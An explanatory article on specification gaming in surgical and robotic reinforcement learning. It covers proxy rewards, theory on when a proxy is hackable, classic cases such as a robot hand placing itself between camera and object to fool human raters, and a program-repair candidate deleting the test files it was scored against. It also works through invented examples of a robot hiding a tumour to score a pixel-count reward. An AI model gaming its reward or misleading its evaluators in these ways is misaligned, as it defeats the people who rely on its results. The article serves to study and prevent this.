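# Specification gaming in surgical and robotic reinforcement learning

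## How robots are trained by reward, and how surgical robots are rewarded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, and in robotics it usually starts from a measurement, such as the distance between a gripper and its target or the force on a probe. This is a proxy reward, because the measurement stands in for what the designer wants done. A robot can sometimes score high on a proxy reward without achieving the intended task, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

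Most surgical robots in hospitals today are instruments that a surgeon steers. With the best known, the da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms follow. Research groups would like the robot to take over some of the smaller, more repetitive parts of an operation. Tissue retraction, grasping soft tissue and pulling it aside to expose what lies beneath, is a popular candidate. It recurs throughout an operation, and the surgeon must either switch between robot arms or direct an assistant to do it.

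### Pulling fat off a kidney tumour

To cut out a kidney tumour that lies under a layer of fat and save the rest of the kidney, a surgeon first has to move the fat. Pore, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated da Vinci arm to do this in *Learning from Demonstrations for Autonomous Soft-tissue Retraction*, then ran the trained policy on a real arm over a synthetic kidney with silicone fat.

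At every time step, the program receives a list of numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the tumour, the point to which the gripper should lift the fat, the gripper's distances from the tumour and from that point, and whether the gripper is open or closed. The tumour's position is assumed to be known from scans taken before the operation. In reinforcement learning, this list is called the state. The program then chooses an action. Along each of three axes, it can move the gripper half a millimetre forward or back, or leave it where it is, which gives 27 possible actions.

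The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. In this study, it is a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. One attempt at the task is called an episode and lasts up to 2,500 steps. The simulator then moves the gripper to a different position above the fat and starts the next episode.

The reward function, the formula that gives the robot a number at each step, has two branches:

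- Before the gripper has hold of the fat, the reward is −k × (distance from gripper to tumour) − 0.5.
- Once it has hold, the reward is −k × (distance from gripper to lifting point).

The constant k scales the distances so that the first branch stays between −1 and −0.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0. Moving towards the tumour therefore raises the reward a little, grasping the fat moves it into the upper range, and lifting the fat brings it up to zero.

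Training aims at the discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, only rewards in the next few steps matter, and when it is near 1, a long detour can be worthwhile. *LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023), a public suite of 12 simulated surgical tasks, sets γ at 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one.

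The usual training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly runs the current policy to collect new attempts, then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. It also limits how much each adjustment can change those probabilities, which keeps the learning stable.

Plain PPO uses no demonstrations, so a policy improves only after it has, by chance, done something that is rewarded. In the kidney task PPO needed about 3.5 million steps, or at least 1,400 episodes, and nobody would allow a robot that much practice inside a person. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021), which covers the same task, cites strict ethical, legal and economic constraints as reasons to train in a simulator, a program that computes how the instruments move and how the tissue deforms.

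A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, and the designer can use those positions in the reward or give them to the policy. In LapGym's simpler tasks, which involve reaching and touching things, policies that received exact positions solved every version that Scheikl and colleagues tried, while policies that received small camera images solved only one, reaching a large coloured sphere. Exact information like this, which an evaluator can read from the simulated world but the robot's sensors cannot supply, is called privileged state.

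### The world, the reading and the reward

The state of the world, s, includes where the tumour lies, how the fat has folded, and whether anything has torn. The sensors, or the simulator in their place, produce a reading o = O(s), and the reward R(o) is computed from that reading. Success at the intended task depends on s itself. The surgeon wants the tumour exposed and the tissue intact, whatever the instruments register.

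Papers in this field don't always distinguish the state from a reading of it. The kidney study uses "state" for six or so quantities that are strictly a reading, since they leave out most of what is true of a kidney. Qian and Ren (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*, do make the distinction, and call the part of the state that reaches the robot its observation. Their example is an ultrasound robot that has to work out where its probe is from the image alone. The policy and the reward function R can also use different readings, and the one that goes into R is the one that matters for specification gaming. For example, a LapGym policy may receive only an image of 64 by 64 pixels while the reward is computed from positions inside the simulation.

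Suppose two states of the world, s₁ and s₂, give the same reading, so that O(s₁) = O(s₂). Then R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)), and the rewards are equal even if the tumour is exposed in s₁ and covered in s₂.

In an invented example from the kidney task, the gripper has lifted fat to the target point in two states, s₁ and s₂. In s₁ it grasped the fat right beside the tumour. In s₂ it grasped the fat far from the tumour, near the edge where the fat is attached. The gripper is closed and in the same position in both states, so every number in the list is the same and the reward is 0 both times, but the tumour is visible only in s₁. Pore and colleagues did observe grasps near the attachment that exposed little or none of the tumour. They detected this by measuring exposure separately from the reward, as the share of the tumour's surface visible to a camera in front of the kidney.

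Training can still produce a good policy when s₁ and s₂ give equal readings. If s₁ is easier to reach, training will probably arrive at it and nobody will notice the flaw. But the final reward is the same for both states, and every step short of the target receives a negative reward. A quick route to the wrong grasp, s₂, can therefore return more than a slow route to the right one, s₁.

The sensors are sometimes the problem, but a better sensor helps only if R uses the information it adds. In the kidney study, the simulator already contained the shape of the fat at every step, but the reward used only a few positions and the state of the gripper.

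### What surgical rewards measure

Most surgical reward functions draw on one or more of four kinds of measurement.

- Tool position: how far an instrument is from where it should be. The kidney reward is of this kind, and so are the rewards of several ultrasound robots in Qian and Ren's survey, which gain when the probe moves closer to the desired position and angle.
- Pixel counts: how much of an image shows the thing of interest. Qian and Ren describe a robot by Bi and colleagues that searches for a blood vessel in the neck. A neural network marks the pixels of the ultrasound image that belong to the vessel, and the reward rises as the marked area grows.
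- Contact and force: whether the robot touches something, and how hard. A probe controller by Ning and colleagues, in the same survey, earns reward when the downward force is in a suitable range and the sideways force is small.
- Simulated events: things that count as having happened because the simulator's code registers them. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024), tissue attaches itself to the gripper automatically once the gripper is within 3 mm of the grasping point and below the tissue surface.

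These kinds of reward overlap. In the safety study by Pore and colleagues, a collision is a contact, but a software event, the intersection of two geometric meshes, triggers the penalty. Designers also combine them. In LapGym, the default reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …, in which each ψ is one measured feature (a distance, a collision, a lost grasp, success at the task) and each w is its weight. Choosing the weights means guessing how many millimetres of progress one collision is worth. Scheikl and colleagues describe their default weights as an attempt at reasonable values, and users can change them.

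Some of these measurements are much easier to get in a simulator than in an operating theatre. Scheikl and colleagues observe that during surgery the endoscope, the camera inside the body, is the only readily available source of information. If a reward depends on the exact distance from gripper to tumour, or on a list of mesh collisions, another system would have to estimate those quantities during surgery.

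### Where surgical reinforcement learning stands

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gallbladder-removal system that is probably the best-known example of autonomous surgery. The system carried out the clipping and cutting stage of the operation on eight pig specimens outside the body, and succeeded on all eight without human help. It learned by imitation rather than from a reward. Its training data was 17 hours of captioned video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, and the network was trained to reproduce what the human operators did. Because SRT-H had no reward function R(o) to maximise or game, its success is not evidence about reward functions.

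The distinction is easy to lose. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, warn readers not to class SRT-H as reinforcement learning, and then do so themselves in their discussion. Their paper, a systematic review from August 2026, is still the most recent broad account of the field. It reports 220 studies, covering imitation learning and large pretrained models as well as reinforcement learning, and sorts them by how close to a patient the testing came:

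| Where the robot was tested | Estimated share of studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 65–70% |
| Phantom or laboratory bench | 15–18% |
| Animal tissue outside the body, or similar deformable material | 8–12% |
| Living animals | 3–5% |
| Clinical settings | under 2% |

The table is good only for rough proportions. The shares are the reviewers' qualitative estimates, which they say are not based on a systematic count. The total is also uncertain. The reviewers describe 220 in one place as the number of studies that passed screening, and in another as the number of references in the whole paper, including regulatory documents and methods guides. If the second is right, there are fewer than 220 experiments. The search ended in March 2026 according to the abstract, but in May 2025, with a few later additions, according to the methods section.

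Shahid and colleagues found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning acting autonomously inside a living human, and a search would be unlikely to miss such a trial. They list one robot with regulatory clearance to remove tissue autonomously, the AquaBeam system for the prostate. It follows a treatment plan that the surgeon defines and uses no reinforcement learning.

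## What counts as specification gaming, tested on the classic robot cases

Published examples from surgery are scarce, so researchers usually explain specification gaming with older cases from other machines. Five are well known: a robot arm that flipped a toy brick, a gripper that hovered in front of a camera, an arm that moved a table, a six-legged robot that walked without using its feet, and a controller for stopping aircraft. At least one of them probably isn't specification gaming.

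*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome the designer intended. This excludes a policy that does badly on both the reward and the task, as well as one that scores high and completes the task by a method nobody expected.

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is meant to find reward. They argue that a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate way to get reward that a weaker one would miss. A mismatch between reward and task is only reward misspecification until a policy exploits it.

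### Other ways to fail

A robot can fail for reasons other than specification gaming, and the reward it collects while failing usually helps to distinguish gaming from other failures. The examples below are invented variations on the kidney task.

| Failure | Invented example | Reward during the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The gripper lifts the fat to the target point from a grasp so far away that the tumour stays covered | High |
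| Reward tampering | A sequence of moves crashes part of the simulator and leaves the reward stuck at its maximum | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward correctly measures exposure, but in training the tumour always lay on the left. The policy learned to pull the left side of the fat, and still does so when the tumour is on the right | High in training, low in the new setting |
| Incomplete learning | The gripper wanders above the fat and never grasps it | Low |
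| Simulator error | The simulated fat tears under its own weight, whatever the gripper does | Unrelated to the policy |

Some real cases fall between these rows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who develop programs with evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning.

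In one anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, and the agents evolved to alternate between eating and not eating. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, because the fitness function rewarded the right behaviour and presenting the objects in random order would have exposed the trick. But Lehman and colleagues classify it under badly specified fitness functions, and Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense of "task specification", which includes the training environment, would also cover it.

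Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that holds the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a clear case from software involving GenProg, a program-repair system. GenProg scored candidate programs by comparing their output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of a flaw in the test, it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

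The line between tampering and gaming is harder to draw on a robot. A gripper that blocks a camera could be exploiting the reward as written or interfering with a sensor. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction somewhat imprecise. They point out that a reward function could in principle forbid every kind of tampering, provided that the effects show up in the state. A workable rule is to call the behavior gaming if the sensor and the code still function as designed, and tampering if they don't. Blocking the camera's view is gaming under this rule, because the camera still accurately records the back of the gripper, while knocking the camera off its mount is tampering.

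Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which real physics would not allow. They count this use of a simulator error as specification gaming because the designer assumed the simulated physics was sound when specifying the task. A simulator bug becomes part of a gaming case only when the policy's high score depends on it.

### When a proxy is hackable

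The definition so far applies to a policy that already exists. Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving a policy on the proxy could ever make it worse at the real task, a question a designer could ask before training.

Suppose there is a true reward that captures exactly what the designer wants. Write J_true(π) for the return that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and J_proxy(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

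J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable. The robot can then raise its score only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, and at worst it leaves the kitchen dirty in exchange, so the owner never ends up worse off.

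That second result holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many policies are stochastic: like the kidney policy, they give each action a probability. Let the cleaning robot do the same, and compare two policies:

- One cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and nothing else. Its proxy return is 0.6 and its true return is 0.6.
- The other cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time. Its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 1.5.

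The robot that never touches the kitchen now scores higher on the proxy. A small gain on something the proxy measures can outweigh a large loss on something it leaves out, and when probabilities are involved, the gain can be arbitrarily small.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. A proxy that leaves out part of the true objective but still ranks some policies above others is therefore hackable.

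The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. A reward function is a list of weights on these frequencies. If two lists of weights rank policies differently, some small shift in the frequencies raises one weighted sum and lowers the other. This shift is possible if the policy's probabilities can change freely in any direction.

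The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction. But if the designer considers a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, some useful proxy is always unhackable over that list, although it may be very different from the one the designer had in mind.

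This means that a surgical robot's designer can't conclude from a formula based on gripper positions that raising the score will always be good for the patient. Even with a very good reward, some policy will score higher than another and yet be worse for the patient. The mathematics assumes a finite number of states, which soft tissue doesn't have, but nothing suggests that the problem would be milder with continuous states.

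The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but doesn't show how likely a failure is. Training may never come near that pair, and the loss in true return may be tiny. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts beneficial behaviour that scores low on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

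They advise limiting which policies the robot can adopt, limiting how strongly training optimises the proxy, or not optimising a reward at all. To show how often hackable proxies go wrong, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Those rewards were built to study the problem, so the result can't be generalised to all rewards. In some experiments of this sort, the true return first rose along with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so someone who checked the robot only early in training would have found nothing wrong.

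### Changing what the sensor receives

In the classic cases, policies reach high scores in different ways. Some create a state in which the measurement is misleading. The reward formula may be sensible, but its input no longer reflects what has happened.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains the best-known example. OpenAI and DeepMind had built a system that uses human comparisons in place of a hand-written reward formula. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one closer to the goal. The system finds the reward function that best explains these choices, trains the policy on it, and collects more comparisons.

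A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters judged flat video from a single viewpoint, where a hand in front of a ball can look the same as a hand around it. If raters prefer clips in which the hand lines up with the object, the learned reward increases for lining up. Training can therefore produce this behavior without any intention to deceive, although OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators".

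OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The post shows the behaviour in an animation but omits how often it occurred and how the researchers caught it, so the case is an anecdote, though a well-documented one. A camera used to detect a tumour has a similar weakness, because an instrument or a fold of tissue can change the picture when the tumour has not changed.

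Touch sensors can be gamed too. One hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and set up a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, and because it has no bumpers on the back, any collisions went undetected. The only evidence is the hobbyist's tweet, so this is an unverified anecdote.

The aircraft case is stranger because there was no physical sensor. In 1997 Robert Feldt, who later co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection, used artificial evolution to design control software for the cable that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane's hook catches the cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the plane quickly and smoothly, with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. A simulator calculated the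 forces, and low forces meant a high score.

Feldt expected a long search, but evolution produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Some controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The scoring formula scored zero force as a perfectly gentle landing. In reality, such a controller would have applied an enormous force to the plane and its pilot.

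Lehman and colleagues classify this case as "unintended debugging" because it revealed a fault that the programmers didn't know about. It also meets both conditions for specification gaming, because the score was close to perfect and the controller was useless for its purpose. The score looked excellent, but the speed with which a supposedly hard problem had been solved revealed that something was wrong. The account is first-hand but gives no figure for how many runs ended this way, so it too is an anecdote.

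### Meeting the measured condition by other means

A measurement from a sensor or simulator can also be accurate but insufficient, because the designer wrongly assumed that the measured result could occur only if the robot did the task.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm trained to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints, with three more in the fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the policy learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. This was incomplete learning, since both the reward and the result were zero.

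Popov and colleagues tried reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In one version the robot received 0.125 when its fingers were near the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

At some point in this design work, the researchers calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the policy learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The height reading was correct for that face, but the brick was still lying on the table.

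Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, in a list of failures they ran into while designing the reward, and show it in a video. Later retellings made it more famous and changed it slightly. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for stacking as the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm isn't touching the brick. In the original paper, that is a faulty version of the reward for grasping. The retellings also tend to omit that the policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions after Popov and colleagues repaired the reward and made some further changes to training. The paper measures that success rate but doesn't report how many training runs produced the flip, so the flip is an anecdote.

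The table case is much less well documented. It appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public spreadsheet, as a one-line summary of a bug report that Chopra filed in 2018. The robot arm was being trained on FetchPush, a standard simulated task in which it pushes a block to a target position on a table. According to the summary, the arm reached the goal by moving the table.

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the block in the current version of FetchPush counts as having arrived when it is less than 5 cm from the target. If the 2018 version used a similar rule and the target stayed fixed in the room, sliding the table could carry the block to the target. The measurement of the block's position would still be accurate. The designers had presumably not considered that the table could move. This explanation is an inference, and the case itself is a secondhand anecdote.

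Repairing the measurement doesn't always help. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peter Krčah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall, static towers, whose centre of gravity was high without any movement. He then scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The next winners had a heavy head on a long pole. Krčah watched them and found that they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some improved their scores nearly tenfold.

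### Declining the task because attempting it costs reward

Sometimes a policy does best, or seems to, by not doing the task. None of the five classic cases works this way, but Popov and colleagues saw it happen with the same bricks. Under one version of the reward, the robot held the brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

As an invented example, suppose 100 steps remain and holding the brick in the air earns a reward of 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. Trying to stack it earns nothing for 10 steps, then 1 per step for the remaining 90 if the attempt succeeds, or nothing if the brick falls. Without discounting, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25/90, or about 28 per cent. A policy that is just learning to stack will be far below that, so training pushes it towards holding the brick, and it never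 gets the practice it needs.

In this example, stacking the bricks still earns the most reward, so a skilled policy would do it. The failure is therefore partly incomplete learning, though the reward steered the policy there. If stacking earned only 0.2 per step, holding the brick would be the best policy under the reward, and further training would not help. Penalties can have the same effect. A surgical policy that loses reward for every contact may do best by never touching the tissue.

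Popov and colleagues got the policy past the grasping stage by adding a reward that grew from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick came closer to its target position. They also had some success with a different approach, starting some attempts with the brick already in the robot's grip so that the policy could learn early how much reward stacking earned.

### Did the six-legged robot game anything?

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot with 18 motors, built to keep walking after an injury. Before the robot is used, an evolutionary algorithm searches a simulator for many different ways of walking. It sorts them by the fraction of time each foot is on the ground, in five levels from 0 to 1, and keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination. Six feet at five levels make 15,625 combinations, and the search found gaits for about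 13,000 of them. When a real leg breaks, the robot tries promising gaits from this collection until one works well enough, usually in about a minute.

In one combination, none of the robot's six feet touch the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this was impossible and was surprised when the search found a way to do it. A video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

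No rule barred the robot from touching the ground with its feet, although people often describe its elbow gait as a loophole in one. The score was speed, and foot contact was only a label for sorting the gaits. Cully and colleagues wanted a wide variety of ways to walk, and the elbow gait was a new one, so Lehman and colleagues list it among unexpected but valid solutions. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so whatever the feet did while the robot was turning over didn't count. The researchers chose this exemption deliberately because they were interested in the steady gait.

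The same elbow gait could be specification gaming if the intended task were different. The real robot carries a depth camera. If the designers had needed that camera to stay upright but had still scored only speed, the gait would have scored well but failed at the task. Krakovna and colleagues place clever solutions and exploited loopholes on a single spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The designer has to say what the intended task is, preferably before seeing the result. A surgical policy that pushed fat aside with closed jaws could also be either a clever solution or a loophole, and a surgeon could tell which only by checking whether the tumour was visible and the tissue undamaged.

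Experts disagree about cases like this. In an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled its gripper, expecting that the arm could now only push the box clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the fingers open and became wedged between them. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the incident, although the arm moved the box to a broad range of positions, as the score was meant to encourage. The result contradicted what the researchers expected of a disabled gripper but still met their goal.

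Even the brick case is less clear-cut under some definitions. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the term reward hacking only when a policy trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. This avoids a weakness in Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which almost every proxy counts as hackable, but it makes the verdict depend on the choice of base policy. If the true reward is for stacked bricks, flipping the brick is no worse than moving the arm at random, since neither stacks anything, but it is clearly worse than having a person steer the arm. For a surgical robot, the natural base policy is a surgeon doing the same step by hand, and almost any gamed policy would do worse than that.

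### The public catalogue and what it can't count

Most of these stories circulate through the spreadsheet that Krakovna started in 2018. She merged several existing lists, including those by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, and Lehman and colleagues, and invited the public to submit more examples through an online form. She then checked whether each submission fitted the definition or was merely surprising. The list began with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by April 2020. Goal misgeneralisation has a separate list.

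Each row gives a short description, a source and, where possible, a video. The sources range from peer-reviewed papers to YouTube videos, blog posts, a bug report and the Roomba owner's tweet, but the format makes them all look equally reliable. Many entries involve evolutionary algorithms or video games, which have little in common with a robot arm except that a system maximised a score.

The catalogue can't show how often specification gaming happens, because it records only the cases where it did. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many reward functions people had tried without trouble, and nobody submits those. The entries are also a selection of the most striking cases. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection.

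There is also an opposite bias, toward underreporting. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers who find a policy exploiting a bug normally fix the bug and carry on without publishing the episode. The flipped brick case is known only because Popov and colleagues included a sentence about what had gone wrong during their work. A surgical robotics group that corrected a faulty reward before its final experiment would have no particular reason to mention it.

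## Camera-based rewards and the hidden tumour

In keyhole surgery, most of the information about the tissue comes from the endoscope, so counting pixels is a natural way to score a robot's work. A program marks the tumour pixels in each image, and the reward depends on how many there are. A robot trained to remove a tumour could exploit this reward by covering the tumour instead. This example and its numbers are invented. There doesn't seem to be a published training run like it, although a thesis or conference talk may describe one.

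### Covering a tumour instead of removing it

Suppose the tumour fills 400 pixels at the start. The reward is the share of those pixels that have gone by the end:

R = (400 − n) / 400

Here n is the number of tumour pixels in the final image. One policy cuts away 90 per cent of the tumour. If the visible area shrinks in proportion, 40 pixels remain and the reward is 0.90. Another policy cuts nothing and drapes a flap of fat over the tumour, so no tumour pixels remain and the reward is 1.00. A perfect operation would also score 1.00, and one that left some tumour visible would score less.

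Covering is probably also easier to learn. A gripper that moves at random through loose fat will sometimes push some over the tumour, while cutting takes a long run of correct movements. Discounting increases the advantage of covering. Suppose the robot receives its reward step by step as the pixel count falls, with a discount factor of 0.995. If the fat covers the tumour at step 40, the return is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.82. If the robot instead cuts away 90 per cent of the tumour at an even pace over 400 steps, the return is about 0.39.

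Without discounting, scoring the change at each step prevents a policy from gaining reward by repeatedly covering and uncovering the tumour, because the changes add up to the difference between the first count and the last. If the designer sets negative changes to zero, however, the policy earns another 1.00 each time it covers the tumour again.

*Reinforcing intra-operative tumour localisation with weak supervision from pre-operative appearances* (2026) describes a reward for change in a setting where the policy cannot cover the tumour. The policy moves a small window through a CT scan, and its reward is the change in a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the window contains a tumour. Unlike a robot in an operation, which changes the scene its camera records, the policy doesn't alter the scan, so it can be misled only where the classifier is wrong.

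Hiding the tumour behind fat is only one way to lower the pixel count. Moving the camera to twice the distance would shrink the tumour to about 100 pixels and score 0.75, and pointing it at the abdominal wall would score 1.00. If the program recognises the tumour by its colour, blood could hide it too.

A simulator can avoid this problem by rendering the same scene without the fat. The flap then doesn't affect the count, which stays at 400 pixels until the robot cuts something. Better still, the reward can use the volume of tumour left in the body, which doesn't depend on a camera. Papar (2026), a student project on simulated tumour removal, also avoided pixel counts. The policy first imitated a spiral cut, then trained on a reward based on the tool's angle to the tumour, its distance from the tumour, the force it applied and the coverage of the tumour's surface. A reward like this has its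 own weaknesses, but a robot couldn't raise it by hiding the tumour from a camera.

### Rewarding exposure

In tissue retraction, the robot has to bring the tumour into view, so the reward can increase with the number of visible tumour pixels. Draping fat over the tumour then lowers the score.

The count still depends on where the camera is. An object's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of tumour pixels without exposing any more of the tumour. The factor of four is approximate because a tumour isn't flat and part of it may fall outside the image.

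The designer can correct for this by dividing the number of visible tumour pixels by the number that would be visible with no fat in the way. How the designer counts parts of the tumour outside the image then matters a great deal. In another invented example, a quarter of the tumour is exposed at the start and the camera is 10 cm away.

| Situation | Visible tumour pixels | Tumour pixels in the image without the fat | Visible share of the tumour inside the image | Visible share of the whole tumour |
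|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The camera moves in to 5 cm | 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The camera moves in to 5 cm and frames only the exposed quarter | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| The camera stays at 10 cm and the gripper exposes half the tumour | 200 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The plain pixel count gives both camera movements a higher score than lifting the fat with the gripper. Dividing by the tumour pixels inside the image removes the gain from moving closer, but gives a perfect score to a close-up of the exposed part. In the last column, anything outside the image counts as hidden, and the score rises only when the gripper lifts the fat. This ratio is easy to compute in a simulator, but during an operation somebody would have to estimate the size and position of the covered part from earlier scans.

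Fixing the camera also stops the policy from gaining reward by moving it, but under a plain count the policy could still gain by pulling the whole kidney towards the lens. A fixed camera is also a poor match for surgery. Scheikl and colleagues explain in the LapGym paper that most keyhole tasks can't be solved from one camera position, and that an assistant usually adjusts the camera's position, direction and zoom as the surgeon works.

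In one LapGym task, the policy moves the endoscope to centre a marked point in the image from a set distance. By default, it earns 0.01 for each step with the point in the frame and 100 for completing the task. It loses reward for being too close or too far away, and for having the point off centre. Because the target is a point, it also has no area that the policy could enlarge by moving closer. However, a point can be in the frame but hidden behind an organ, so the reward for keeping it in the frame doesn't test whether it is visible.

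A harder version of the task adds an instrument that must touch the point. The default reward depends on the instrument's position, its collisions and the final touch. It has no camera terms, so the policy has to learn that a useful view helps it reach the point. Scheikl and colleagues say they could have added camera terms, but warn that designing rewards this way is tedious at best and can bias how the policy does the task.

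### What to do when the target disappears

A pixel-based reward needs a rule for images that contain no target. Such an image counts as complete success under the removal reward but complete failure under the exposure reward.

If the program keeps the last reading until the target reappears, a policy can reach a good reading and then block the view while it does something else. A penalty for losing sight of the target discourages this, but also discourages moving an instrument across the image when the task requires it.

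Aghajani Pedram, Ferguson and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Synergic Learning for Autonomous Manipulation of Deformable Tissues via Surgical Robots*, had to deal with the problem in practice. Two simulated graspers pulled on a sheet of tissue to bring marked points on it to chosen places in the camera image. The reward was

R = 1 / √(e² + 10⁻⁸)

where e is the combined distance, in pixels, between the marked points and their intended places.

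While the policy was still trying random actions, the graspers often passed over the marked points and hid them. Aghajani Pedram and colleagues paused learning until the points came back into view. Under this rule, a policy is neither rewarded nor penalised while its target is hidden.

Partial occlusion was harder to handle. The program took the centre of the part of a point it could still detect as the point's position, so a grasper that covered half of a point appeared to move it. A false reading could change the reward greatly. An error of 12.5 pixels, which the researchers treated as good enough to stop, gives a reward of 0.08, while an error of exactly zero would give 10,000. Aghajani Pedram and colleagues report that partial occlusion made the reward noisy, and that repeatedly lowering and raising the learning rate helped to overcome this. They don't report any policy that learned to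 exploit the noise, so this is a known measurement fault rather than a case of gaming.

### A perfect lift with the tumour still covered

The best evidence on surgical robots that score well but leave a tumour covered comes from rewards that don't use camera images. In *Soft Tissue Simulation Environment to Learn Manipulation Tasks in Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Tagliabue, Pore and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on an earlier version of the kidney task. As in the later version, the reward used only the tool's position and whether the gripper was open or closed.

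The 2020 paper prints this formula without minus signs in front of the distances. With a positive scaling constant, it would reward the gripper for staying away from the tumour. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes a reward for approaching, the learning curve runs from −1 to 0, and the same group's 2021 paper gives the formula with the minus signs.

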